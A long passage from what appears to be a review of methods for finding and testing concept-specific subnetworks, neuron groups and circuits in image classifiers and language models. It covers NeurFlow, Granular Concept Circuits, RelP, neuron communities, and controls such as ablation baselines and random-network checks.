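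These tests use a dog path only on pictures that the network already classifies as dogs, so they can't detect a path that labels every picture "dog". Pan and Rajan's modules had this defect before they restored the units for other classes. Yu and colleagues' false positive rate is therefore an important measurement that the later work lacks.

Clustering also suggests that one class can have several paths. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, paths in different clusters of the same class had an average similarity of 0.32, the same as for paths from different classes. On handwritten digits, one cluster contained 4s that look like 9s. However, a clustering algorithm divides any collection into groups, so the low similarity between clusters is partly a result of the method.

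### NeurFlow

A critical decision path identifies units but doesn't describe what they detect or which connections between them matter. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, address both by defining a unit's concept as the image patches that activate it most. They built a tree for each class as follows:

1. Collect the pictures that the network assigns to the class, and cut them into patches of three sizes, giving about 2,500 patches.
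2. Start at the class's output, and find the 50 patches that activate it most. These patches are its concept.
3. Find the output's "core concept neurons". These are the units in the previous layer whose removal would replace as many of those 50 patches as possible with others.
4. Treat each of these units as a new target, find its 50 patches and its core units, and continue towards the input.
5. Divide each unit's patches into groups of similar patches, and weight each connection separately for each group.
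6. Put units into the same group if they respond to similar patches, and add up the connection weights between groups.

V(a) is unit a's concept, and V(a; S) is its concept after removing a set of units S. The ideal core is the set S of at most τ units that minimizes the overlap |V(a; S) ∩ V(a)|. For example, if a unit's four best patches show three ears and a leaf, and only the leaf is still among the best four after removing S, the overlap is 1.

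Trying every set would take too long, so Cao and colleagues keep the τ units (usually 16) with the largest absolute contributions. They calculate T(a, s), the contribution of unit s to unit a, by summing integrated gradients over a's patches. A connection's weight is T(a, s) divided by the sum of the absolute contributions of a's core units. For the head unit in the two-layer example, the ear, fur and grass connections would have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

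Step 5 helps with mixed units. If a unit responds to both wheels and faces, its connection from a curve detector can have a large weight for wheels and a small one for faces, a difference that a single weight per connection would hide.

Cao and colleagues tested NeurFlow on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, using the ImageNet validation set. For 50 target units, the core sets almost always changed the concept more than 100 random sets of the same size did. Random sets are easy to beat, so this is weak evidence for their claim that the core sets are near-optimal. They also compared NeurFlow with choosing the input units with the largest weights. The remaining overlap, which would be 1 if all 50 patches stayed the same, was lower with NeurFlow by an average of 0.082 in ResNet50 (about four patches) and 0.013 in GoogLeNet (less than one patch).

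The effect on the network's accuracy was clearer. Cao and colleagues removed the core units for 50 classes, and in a separate test kept only the core units. Removing them lowered accuracy much more than removing equally many random units. Removing them from one of GoogLeNet's last layers cut accuracy almost to zero, while removing random units had little effect. Keeping only the core units preserved accuracy far better than keeping random ones. The results were unstable with τ = 4 or 8, but the loss of accuracy was negligible with τ = 20 or 24.

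The limit τ applies to each target, so it doesn't limit the size of the whole subnetwork. If τ is 16, the output has 16 core units, and those can have up to 256 core units in total in the layer before. The total is lower when some units serve several targets.

The core units that matter for a class also overlap strongly with the ones found by Khakzar and colleagues' activation-times-gradient score, with an F1 score of 0.72 in ResNet50 and 0.79 in GoogLeNet. NeurFlow adds the connections and the groups.

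NeurFlow can also help explain mistakes. Earlier work used captions to argue that ResNet50 associates bees with flower petals. In the tree for "bee", Cao and colleagues found groups of units for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. They scored a group's response to a picture by dividing each unit's activation by that unit's highest value and taking the geometric mean, which is near zero if any unit is inactive. Most pictures wrongly labeled "bee" scored high for petals and green backgrounds. Removing either group changed the prediction to another class, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

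### Granular Concept Circuits

NeurFlow starts at a class, so its tree mixes everything that contributes to that class. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, instead start with a picture and produce a separate circuit for each of several things in it. Their method runs forward, from units inside the network towards the output:

1. Choose the starting units. A unit qualifies if its activation on the picture is in the top 1% of its activations over the whole dataset.
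2. Set a starting unit to zero, and measure how much each unit in the next layer falls.
3. Keep a connection only if it passes both of the tests below.
4. Repeat from the newly added units until no connection passes.

For a source unit s and a target unit t in the next layer, the neuron sensitivity score is

S_NS(s, t) = max(0, a(t) − a(t; s = 0)) / Σ max(0, a(u) − a(u; s = 0))

Here a(t) is the target's normal activation, a(t; s = 0) is its activation after setting the source to zero, and the sum runs over all units u in the next layer. If setting the source to zero lowers one unit's activation by 6, lowers another's by 3 and raises a third's by 1, their scores are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

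The semantic flow score is

S_SF(s, t) = |top(s) ∩ top(t)| / |top(s)|

where top(s) is the set of pictures that activate s most. If s and t share four of their top ten pictures, the score is 0.4. This test removes connections between units that influence each other but respond to unrelated things.

The threshold for sensitivity comes from a statistical method for finding extreme values, and the threshold for semantic flow is the average over the units in the next layer. For a picture of a scoreboard, the extraction method found 17 circuits in ResNet50, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock.

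The sensitivity score is zero for inhibitory connections. In the "exclusive or" network, h2 lowers the output when both inputs are on. Removing its connection to the output raises the output, so that connection scores zero. A circuit for "both inputs on" therefore can't include the connection that makes the network's answer correct.

Kwon and colleagues removed the circuits for 100 random ImageNet pictures and measured the average score of the network's output. For comparison, they removed the same number of random units, and the same number from outside the circuits:

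| Units removed | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

The average fall was 8.6 for the circuits, 2.4 for random units and 1.6 for units outside the circuits. In three vision transformers, where the units come from the MLPs, removing the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.6% to 39.7%. Removing random units lowered it only to 72.8%.

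These results show that the circuits matter for the network's answer. Kwon and colleagues also describe them as faithful, meaning that a circuit is sufficient to produce the answer, but they never test a circuit with everything else removed. A stricter comparison would remove the same number of strongly active units, since the starting units are all unusually active. A drop in the class's score also doesn't confirm that the flag circuit represents flags.

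The semantic test may also make the method less precise. Removing and adding connections in the last block of ResNet50 in order of importance gave slightly steeper curves for an earlier gradient-based method by Rajaram and colleagues. That method produces a single circuit, so Kwon and colleagues trade some precision for separate circuits.

### Directions instead of units

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) also build a graph of concepts and connections, but its nodes are vectors rather than hidden units. They divide each of 50 pictures of a class into regions with similar activations in a layer, then cluster the regions from all the pictures. Each node is the center of a cluster and has one entry for each channel in the layer.

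To weight a connection, they train a linear classifier to separate the earlier concept's regions from random pictures. This gives a direction in the earlier layer's activations. The weight is the share of the later concept's regions for which a small step in that direction moves the later layer's activations closer to the later concept. A weight of 0.9 means the step helps for 90% of the regions, but it doesn't measure how much it helps.

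Kowal and colleagues applied the method to convolutional networks and transformers. Suppressing one of the discovered concepts in each of four layers lowered accuracy faster than suppressing random directions. The graphs had the most concepts, up to about 20 per layer, at 30 to 40% of the network's depth. The last layer had only about two, typically the object and its background. A four-layer graph took an average of 15 minutes to build, and a graph of all layers took 36 hours.

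Like the directions that Chormai and colleagues search for, these nodes can capture distributed concepts but don't identify a small set of units to inspect or remove. Kwon and colleagues asked 33 people to compare the two methods, and 70% thought Granular Concept Circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts. The survey measured how the pictures looked to people, so it doesn't show which method describes the network better.

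### Where the user's concept enters

None of these methods takes a set of examples and a contrast set directly:

| Method | What the user supplies | Where tracing starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | A class | Class output | One path |
| Khakzar and colleagues | One picture | Predicted class's output | One path |
| Xie and colleagues | One picture, or all inputs assigned to a class | Predicted class's output | One path per picture, or merged paths |
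| Cao and colleagues | A class | Class output | A tree of unit groups |
| Kwon and colleagues | One or more pictures | Strongly active units | One circuit per starting unit |
| Kowal and colleagues | A class | Clusters of image regions | A graph of directions |

An attribute such as "striped" has no output of its own, but a user of Kwon and colleagues' method can supply several pictures and look for circuits they share. Pictures of a tank, a minibus and a moving van shared a circuit for wheels, and pictures of a daisy and a peacock shared one for a radiating pattern. A user could also find a unit that detects stripes and trace backwards from it with NeurFlow's procedure, which works for any target unit.

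Tracing can also start from a model's mistake. Kwon and colleagues studied a picture of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet50 had labeled "soccer ball". The schipperke score rose when they set a circuit related to soccer balls to zero, and also when they doubled the activations of a circuit related to schipperkes.

When a network mistakes dogs for cats, tracing the cat score alone would find many units that respond to any animal. A user could instead trace the cat score minus the dog score, so that units supporting both animals about equally contribute little. If the fur unit adds 5.2 to the cat score and 4.2 to the dog score, it contributes only 1 to the difference. Repeating this for many such mistakes and keeping the units that recur, as Xie and colleagues do for classes, would give a subnetwork for the error. The user would still need correctly classified dogs for comparison.

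## Neuron groups in the feed-forward layers of language models

Tracing can also start from a language model's score for its next word, with the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers (MLPs) as the hidden units. For several years, most circuit research on language models avoided these neurons because they seemed too hard to interpret. Studies from 2026 returned to them and found that small groups of them can control a grammatical rule, a step in recalling a fact, or the choice of a common phrase.

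### What a neuron contributes

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, called the residual stream. Every attention part and every MLP reads this list and adds something to it, and the model predicts the next token from the final result. In most recent models, an MLP neuron has two sets of incoming weights, g and u, and one set of outgoing weights, w. Its activation is

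a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the residual stream after rescaling. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream. The first factor works as a gate, since it is close to zero when g · x is strongly negative. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can add w or subtract it. The text affects how much of w the neuron adds, but w itself never changes.

A neuron can look like a mixture of concepts if we judge it by the texts that activate it, even though it contributes the same thing each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that adds the token "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel. The name John does not appear in an automated description of when the neuron activates.

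### The turn to learned features, and back

Shone and Dunlap list three observations that led researchers away from neurons. Many neurons activate on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons at once.

The usual explanation for the first observation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons. If cats activate neurons 1 and 2 while cars activate neurons 1 and 3, neuron 1 responds to both concepts, but each pair identifies one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to recover such combinations. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations from more features than the layer has neurons, with only a few features active at a time.

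Arora and colleagues point out several drawbacks of autoencoders. They never reconstruct activations exactly, so a circuit made of learned features also has error terms that nobody can interpret. One concept can be split across several features, and each model needs its own autoencoders.

In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of uninterpretable neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were interpretable. At least 99% were interpretable after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged.

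Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others.

That sparsity figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so a full list of the neurons at work is longer for larger models.

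In both studies of sparsity, the set of neurons can change with every token. A concept-specific subnetwork also requires the same neurons to matter across many inputs.

### Subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject, and compared them with circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. Their inputs came in pairs, such as "The parents", which takes "are", and "The parent", which takes "is". In harder examples, another noun came between the subject and the verb. The quantity m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form.

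They tested a circuit by replacing the activations of all other nodes with their averages:

- faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)
- completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every node has its average activation. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with nothing, 4.6 with only the circuit and 1.4 without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Faithfulness corresponds to sufficiency and completeness to necessity.

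To choose the neurons, Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP (relevance patching):

1. Run the model on both sentences of a pair, and subtract each neuron's activation on the second from its activation on the first.
2. Calculate the gradient of m, treating the nonlinear parts of the model as constants. These include the attention pattern, the rescaling factor and the curved part of Swish.
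3. Where the model multiplies two numbers, halve the gradient. If the numbers are 3 and 2, multiplying each by its gradient credits each with 6, for a total of 12, although their product is only 6. Halving fixes the total.
4. Multiply the difference from step 1 by the gradient, average over 300 pairs, and keep the neurons with the highest scores.

The second sentence serves as a contrast set, so a neuron that is equally active for "parent" and "parents" scores zero, no matter how much it contributes to predicting a verb.

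In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out pairs, and autoencoder circuits needed about as many features. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because those comparisons used the MLP's outputs, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Using the activations before this mixing made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and learned features. The results were similar in two Gemma 2 models.

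Two hundred neurons is a tiny share of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons the model has at every position. But the test leaves attention running normally, and m compares only two forms of one verb, so a circuit could score perfectly even if the model's top prediction was some other word. The connections were also less sparse than the neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

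### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied questions that take more steps than agreement. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. RelP picked out 257 neurons for this question. The researchers selected 23 whose automated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

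They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

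This is good evidence that a few neurons can control an intermediate step. But the labels are only approximate. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". The researchers also chose a separate multiplier for each group and selected the 23 neurons by hand, so the six-part circuit leaves out more than 90% of the neurons that RelP found.

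### Neuron communities

Arora and colleagues started from tasks that people had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead looked for groups of neurons that recur across ordinary text, without specifying any concept. They used Llama-3.1-8B and about ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts:

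1. For each prompt, score every neuron at the last token by |activation × gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction|. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. Count how often each pair of neurons appears together, and convert the count into a z-score, which measures how far it exceeds what the neurons' separate frequencies would predict. Connect pairs with a count of at least 5 and a z-score of at least 8.
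3. Divide the graph into communities with the Leiden algorithm, a successor to the Louvain algorithm that Horta and colleagues used. Repeat at six resolutions, since higher ones give smaller groups.
4. Set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which are among the top five on more than 20% of prompts, and discard communities with more than 128 neurons.
5. Test each community on another ten million prompts.

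The z-score prevents neurons from being linked merely because each appears on many prompts. If two neurons each appear on 1% of ten million prompts, they should appear together about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. A count of 1,050 is therefore unremarkable, but a count of 1,300 gives a z-score of about 9.5.

The tests in step 5 use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), to measure how much an intervention changes the model's probabilities for the next token. Here p is each token's original probability and q is its new one. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability has dropped to 82%, and 0.7 means about half.

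A community passes on a prompt if one set of its layers meets three conditions:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

Without the third test, a community could look sufficient in layers that the prediction didn't depend on, because any group of neurons, even an empty one, would pass there.

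### Six neurons for "an"

One community of six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but setting the six neurons to zero changes it to "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues checked both directions of the match. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in the article "an". They also sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without regard to whether the community passed:

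| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Keep only four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers can produce almost all of these layers' contribution to the prediction. Removing just the six neurons harms the prediction more than removing nearly all the neurons in those layers. One possible reason is that some of the other neurons push the prediction towards words like "crucial", and nothing counteracts them once the six are gone.

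The six neurons partly duplicate one another. On 100 prompts, Shilov and colleagues kept different subsets of the group and removed everything else in the six layers except the always-on neurons. The average divergence was 4.56 with none of the six, 0.68 with only the layer-14 neuron, and 0.07 with the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons. Yet the divergence was at most 0.07 when they left out only the layer-14 neuron. Removing one neuron at a time could therefore lead researchers to conclude that none of the six matters.

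Other communities depend much more on a single neuron. One community of seven neurons copies a name from earlier in the text, and removing one particular neuron from it raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What 10.3% coverage means

Shilov and colleagues found a community that passed all three tests on 10.3% of held-out prompts. They call these prompts "explained", but the explanation can be very partial. A prompt counts if a community accounts for the contribution of a single layer's MLP neurons at the last token, while the other layers and all the attention parts work normally. The share is 8.7% if one community has to account for at least four layers at once, and 3.3% for at least twelve. (This is coverage of all prompts, whereas the coverage of a concept's subnetwork is a share of that concept's inputs.)

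With thousands of communities and many combinations of layers to try, some will pass by chance. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers. The shuffled groups explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones, so most of the coverage depends on which neurons are grouped together. The rest may come from cases where one neuron produces most of the effect and the others in its group contribute little.

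The same experiment tested other ways of choosing the top five neurons. Ranking by activation alone gave 2.7% coverage, as did ranking by activation multiplied by the size of the outgoing weights, so neither did better than shuffling. The second score closely resembles the influence score in Livanos and Davidson's backbones, so this result casts doubt on methods that mine activity without checking its effect on the output, although Livanos and Davidson used different networks and tests.

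This method assigns concepts to communities only after finding them. Shilov and colleagues took 5,281 communities from one resolution and gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, examples of each community's effects. That model assigned 42.3% of the communities to common phrases such as "each other" and 19.5% to suppressing particular words. Only 2.9% dealt with grammar, but these accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the labelled communities explained. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

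Someone with a concept in mind can run examples of it through the tests to see which communities pass, but it may be that none do. The method analyzes only the last token, so it misses groups that work across several positions. At each resolution, it also assigns every neuron to only one community, even if the neuron serves several purposes.

### Starting from a concept

A user can instead search for one concept directly, as in the ranking of personality neurons by average precision. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, rank neurons by their effect on words related to the concept:

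1. Run the model on examples of the concept, and average its last-layer representations over all tokens and examples to get one "concept vector".
2. List some words that represent the concept.
3. Feed the concept vector into the model as if it were a token.
4. Set each neuron to zero in turn, convert its layer's output directly into word probabilities, and add up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of the listed words.
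5. Keep the neurons with the largest totals.

The method needs one test per neuron rather than one for every pair of neuron and example. The shortcut in step 4 skips the later layers, so it measures only what a neuron adds directly to the listed words.

Kavuri and colleagues used 2,000 hateful comments to find ten "hate" neurons in GPT-2 Large. On ten of those comments, removing the neurons cut the average probability of the correct last word to about 0.0005%, compared with 10% after removing the neurons found by an earlier method. Kavuri and colleagues take this as evidence that their neurons represent hate speech. However, a uniform guess over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give 0.002%, so removing the neurons may simply have broken the model. They report no test on harmless sentences, and their method does not exclude neurons that the model needs for every sentence.

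Their experiment on gender is more convincing because it has a contrast. They scored each neuron by its effect on words like "he" and "king" minus its effect on words like "she" and "queen", and then did the reverse. The test was whether the model gave more probability to masculine or feminine words after reading a short biography:

| Neurons set to zero | Correct for men | Correct for women |
|---|---|---|
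| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 male neuron | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 11 male neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 female neuron | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| 11 female neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% |

These neurons clearly affect one gender's words more than the other's. It is less clear whether they represent gender more broadly, because the method selected them for their effect on gendered words and the test also measured gendered words.

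In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by the text that activates them and by what they add to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### An agreement circuit during training

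All these searches examine fully trained models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed subject–verb agreement through training in one run of the language model Pythia-1B and ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410M. It used pairs of phrases like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet".

The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B got 99.0% of the pairs right, slightly more than the 94.8% it got at the end. The neurons behind this behaviour kept changing. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject's position with RelP and estimated how many it took to account for half the effect. In Pythia-1B, the number was about 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Across models, the number generally fell during training, but not steadily. In two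 of the smaller models, it rebounded sharply at the same points where training became unstable.

The neurons changed less than the route that carried the subject's number to the verb's position. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already in the larger set at step 8,000, and 18 were still there at the end. Attention consists of several parallel "heads", and at first two heads in the last layer carried the subject's number. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier carried most of this information, and the neurons increasingly fed into that head.

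For the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond strongly to plural nouns. The head carries this information to the verb's position, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of the verb forms.

The correct verb's average lead in log-probability was 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduced the lead to 0.76, so the circuit accounts for 78% of it. To test sufficiency, Yao and colleagues replaced the circuit's activations with those from the other sentence of the pair. The lead went from +3.48 to −2.29, 83% of the way to the −3.48 that a complete switch would give. This is a weaker test than keeping only the circuit, because the rest of the model still operates.

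The circuit is much smaller than the one Arora and colleagues found, but it covers one route in a different model, and Yao and colleagues don't consider it the complete mechanism. They added some neurons by hand and removed three that made little difference. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, with 73% necessity and 82% sufficiency, but failed on sentences with an added adverb.

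## Testing a subnetwork, and whether it is the only one

Yao and colleagues tested their agreement circuit by replacing its activations and by trying it on new sentences, where adding a single adverb made it fail. Researchers can run similar tests on any candidate subnetwork, whichever method found it. They can remove it, keep only it, compare it with random units, and repeat these tests on new inputs and other concepts. A subnetwork can pass several of these tests without being specific to its concept, and many different subnetworks can pass the same tests.

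### The basic tests

Suppose a search has produced a subnetwork for dogs. The tests are:

- Remove the subnetwork and leave everything else intact. The network should stop recognizing dogs.
- Keep only the subnetwork. The network should still recognize dogs.
- Do both with many random sets of units of the same size, taken from the same layers. They should have much less effect.
- Repeat the tests on new pictures of dogs and on other animals. Removing the dog subnetwork should do little harm to the recognition of cats.

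Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, applied the first three tests to 75 circuits for a copying task in language models. Removing a circuit cut accuracy to at most 0.44%. In all but the smallest model, keeping only the circuit preserved at least 80% of the accuracy. Every circuit also did better than 100 random sets with the same number of connections.

The result of a keep-only test depends on how strict the test is. A strict test keeps only the selected connections, while a lenient one keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. For one small set of connections in the largest model, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that accuracy was 85 percentage points higher in the lenient test than in the strict one. A subnetwork can also pass the test by using units that were inactive in the full network, as Khakzar and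 colleagues showed for pruned paths.

Testing a subnetwork on new inputs covers only a sample of the inputs the network might receive. Certified circuits come with a proof, but it holds only for small neighborhoods around particular inputs.

Random units are an easy comparison, because most units in a large network have little effect on any one input. A harder comparison uses random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of tests. The equivalent check for a neural network is to repeat the whole search on copies with random weights. If k of B random copies give a result at least as good as the trained network's, then

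p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies and none as good, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

A result that beats guessing can still fail this check. For example, simple classifiers used the activations of the language model BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They beat guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomized copies of BERT. Béna and Goodman apply the same idea when they compare masks on trained and random networks.

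### What replaces the removed activation

Changing the value that replaces a removed unit's activation can reverse the conclusion. Options include zero, the unit's average activation, its activation on another input (resampling), and its activation on an input chosen for a particular purpose (patching).

Suppose a dog classifier adds up two units. The "base" unit has an activation of 5 on every picture. The "snout" unit has an activation of 4 on dogs and 0 on everything else, and half the pictures show dogs. The dog score for a picture of a dog is then 9, and ablating one unit changes it as follows:

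| Replacement value | Score after ablating the base unit | Score after ablating the snout unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 5 |
| Average over all pictures | 9 | 7 |
| Average over dogs | 9 | 9 |
| Value from another dog | 9 | 9 |
| Value from a cat | 9 | 5 |

Zero ablation makes the base unit look more important than the snout unit, although the base unit carries no information about the picture. Zero ablation measures whether the network depends on a unit, and the network does depend on the base unit if it labels a picture "dog" only when the score is above 8.5. But a unit can be essential to the network without being specific to dogs.

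Swapping in the value from a cat separates the two units, but swapping in one from another dog doesn't, because both dogs have snouts. The input that supplies the replacement value therefore serves as the contrast set.

The choice of replacement values can also change which subnetwork a search finds. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC, a search that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. With the same threshold, the circuits it found averaged 353 connections when the replacement values came from other inputs and 2,195 when they were zero.

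*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compares replacement values for ablated connections in a model of the fly's visual system. The model is recurrent, not feed-forward, but its 604 types of connection are few enough to ablate one by one. Dhawan listed the 20 most important connections under zero ablation, under mean ablation and under patching with values from a different motion stimulus. On average, only five to seven connections were on all three lists.

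Averages can also carry information about the input being tested. When Dhawan took them from the same moving pattern shown to the model, tiny sets of connections seemed to be sufficient. In 16 of 20 cases, the search found a set (median size 4.5 connections) that reproduced the model's response on at least six of eight clips. But only three of those sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output, so the supposedly removed connections were still supplying the answer through their averages. With zero ablation, the search found no sufficient set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten models.

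The table's average over dogs has the same problem. It leaves the snout unit's full contribution in place, so a keep-only test could pass even if the subnetwork omits the snout unit. The average should come from a mixture of inputs that doesn't favor the concept.

Zhang's restoration test avoids the choice of a replacement value, because it repairs a damaged network instead of ablating a healthy one.

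### Twelve neurons with no question-specific content

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a real group of neurons that behaves like the base unit. In the first of two studies, Yavuz gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the other letter.

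Yavuz ranked the MLP neurons in two layers by the effect of setting them to zero. The final group contained the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by a gradient estimate. All the interventions were at the last token of the prompt:

| Intervention | Median fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | 27% |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | 0% |
| Give the 12 neurons their average over other capital questions | 0% |
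| Give them their values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Give them their values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |

This group looks convincing by the usual standards. It has a clear effect, while random neurons from the same layers have none. The effects of its individual neurons add up almost exactly to the effect of the whole group. The group also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions, and the results held when Yavuz rephrased the original questions.

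Yet the neurons seem to carry no information about any particular question. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. Setting them to zero removes a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, while swapping their values between questions barely changes that signal. The nearly constant signal also explains the group's success on new questions, which would normally count in its favor.

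A random-unit control shows only that the chosen units matter more than typical ones. Units that the network needs for every input would also pass this test, so it can't establish that a subnetwork is specific to a concept. Establishing specificity requires a content-matched control, which replaces the units' values with values from inputs that resemble the originals but lack the concept.

Such a control tests only the differences between the two sets of inputs. All of Yavuz's replacement values came from other capital questions, so the 12 neurons could still be specific to capital questions, or to questions with two options. Testing the first possibility would require replacement values from two-option questions on other topics.

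### The Lion King example

Yavuz's second study began with an example from Cammarata's essay. Asked a riddle about *The Lion King*, the language model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar". Removing 18 neurons changes its answer to "Simba" and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

This shows that the 18 neurons matter, but not whether all 18 are needed or whether other groups would have the same effect. Yavuz studied both issues in three smaller models, using new groups of 12 neurons. The models were given two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those that a model answered correctly by a large enough margin.

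For each chain, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched them with their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer "flips" if the model then gives Simba a higher score than Scar. A group of 12 neurons has only 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains flipped by the 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
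| Chains flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the Lion King chain | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, range over chains | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped chains with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary, and in many chains two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer.

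Whether such subsets exist depends partly on the original margin. Suppose patching each of four neurons lowers the margin by 2. If the margin starts at 3, any two neurons flip the answer, so the four neurons can be split into two disjoint pairs that each flip it. If the margin starts at 5, flipping the answer takes three neurons, and any two sets of three overlap, so no two disjoint sets can each flip it.

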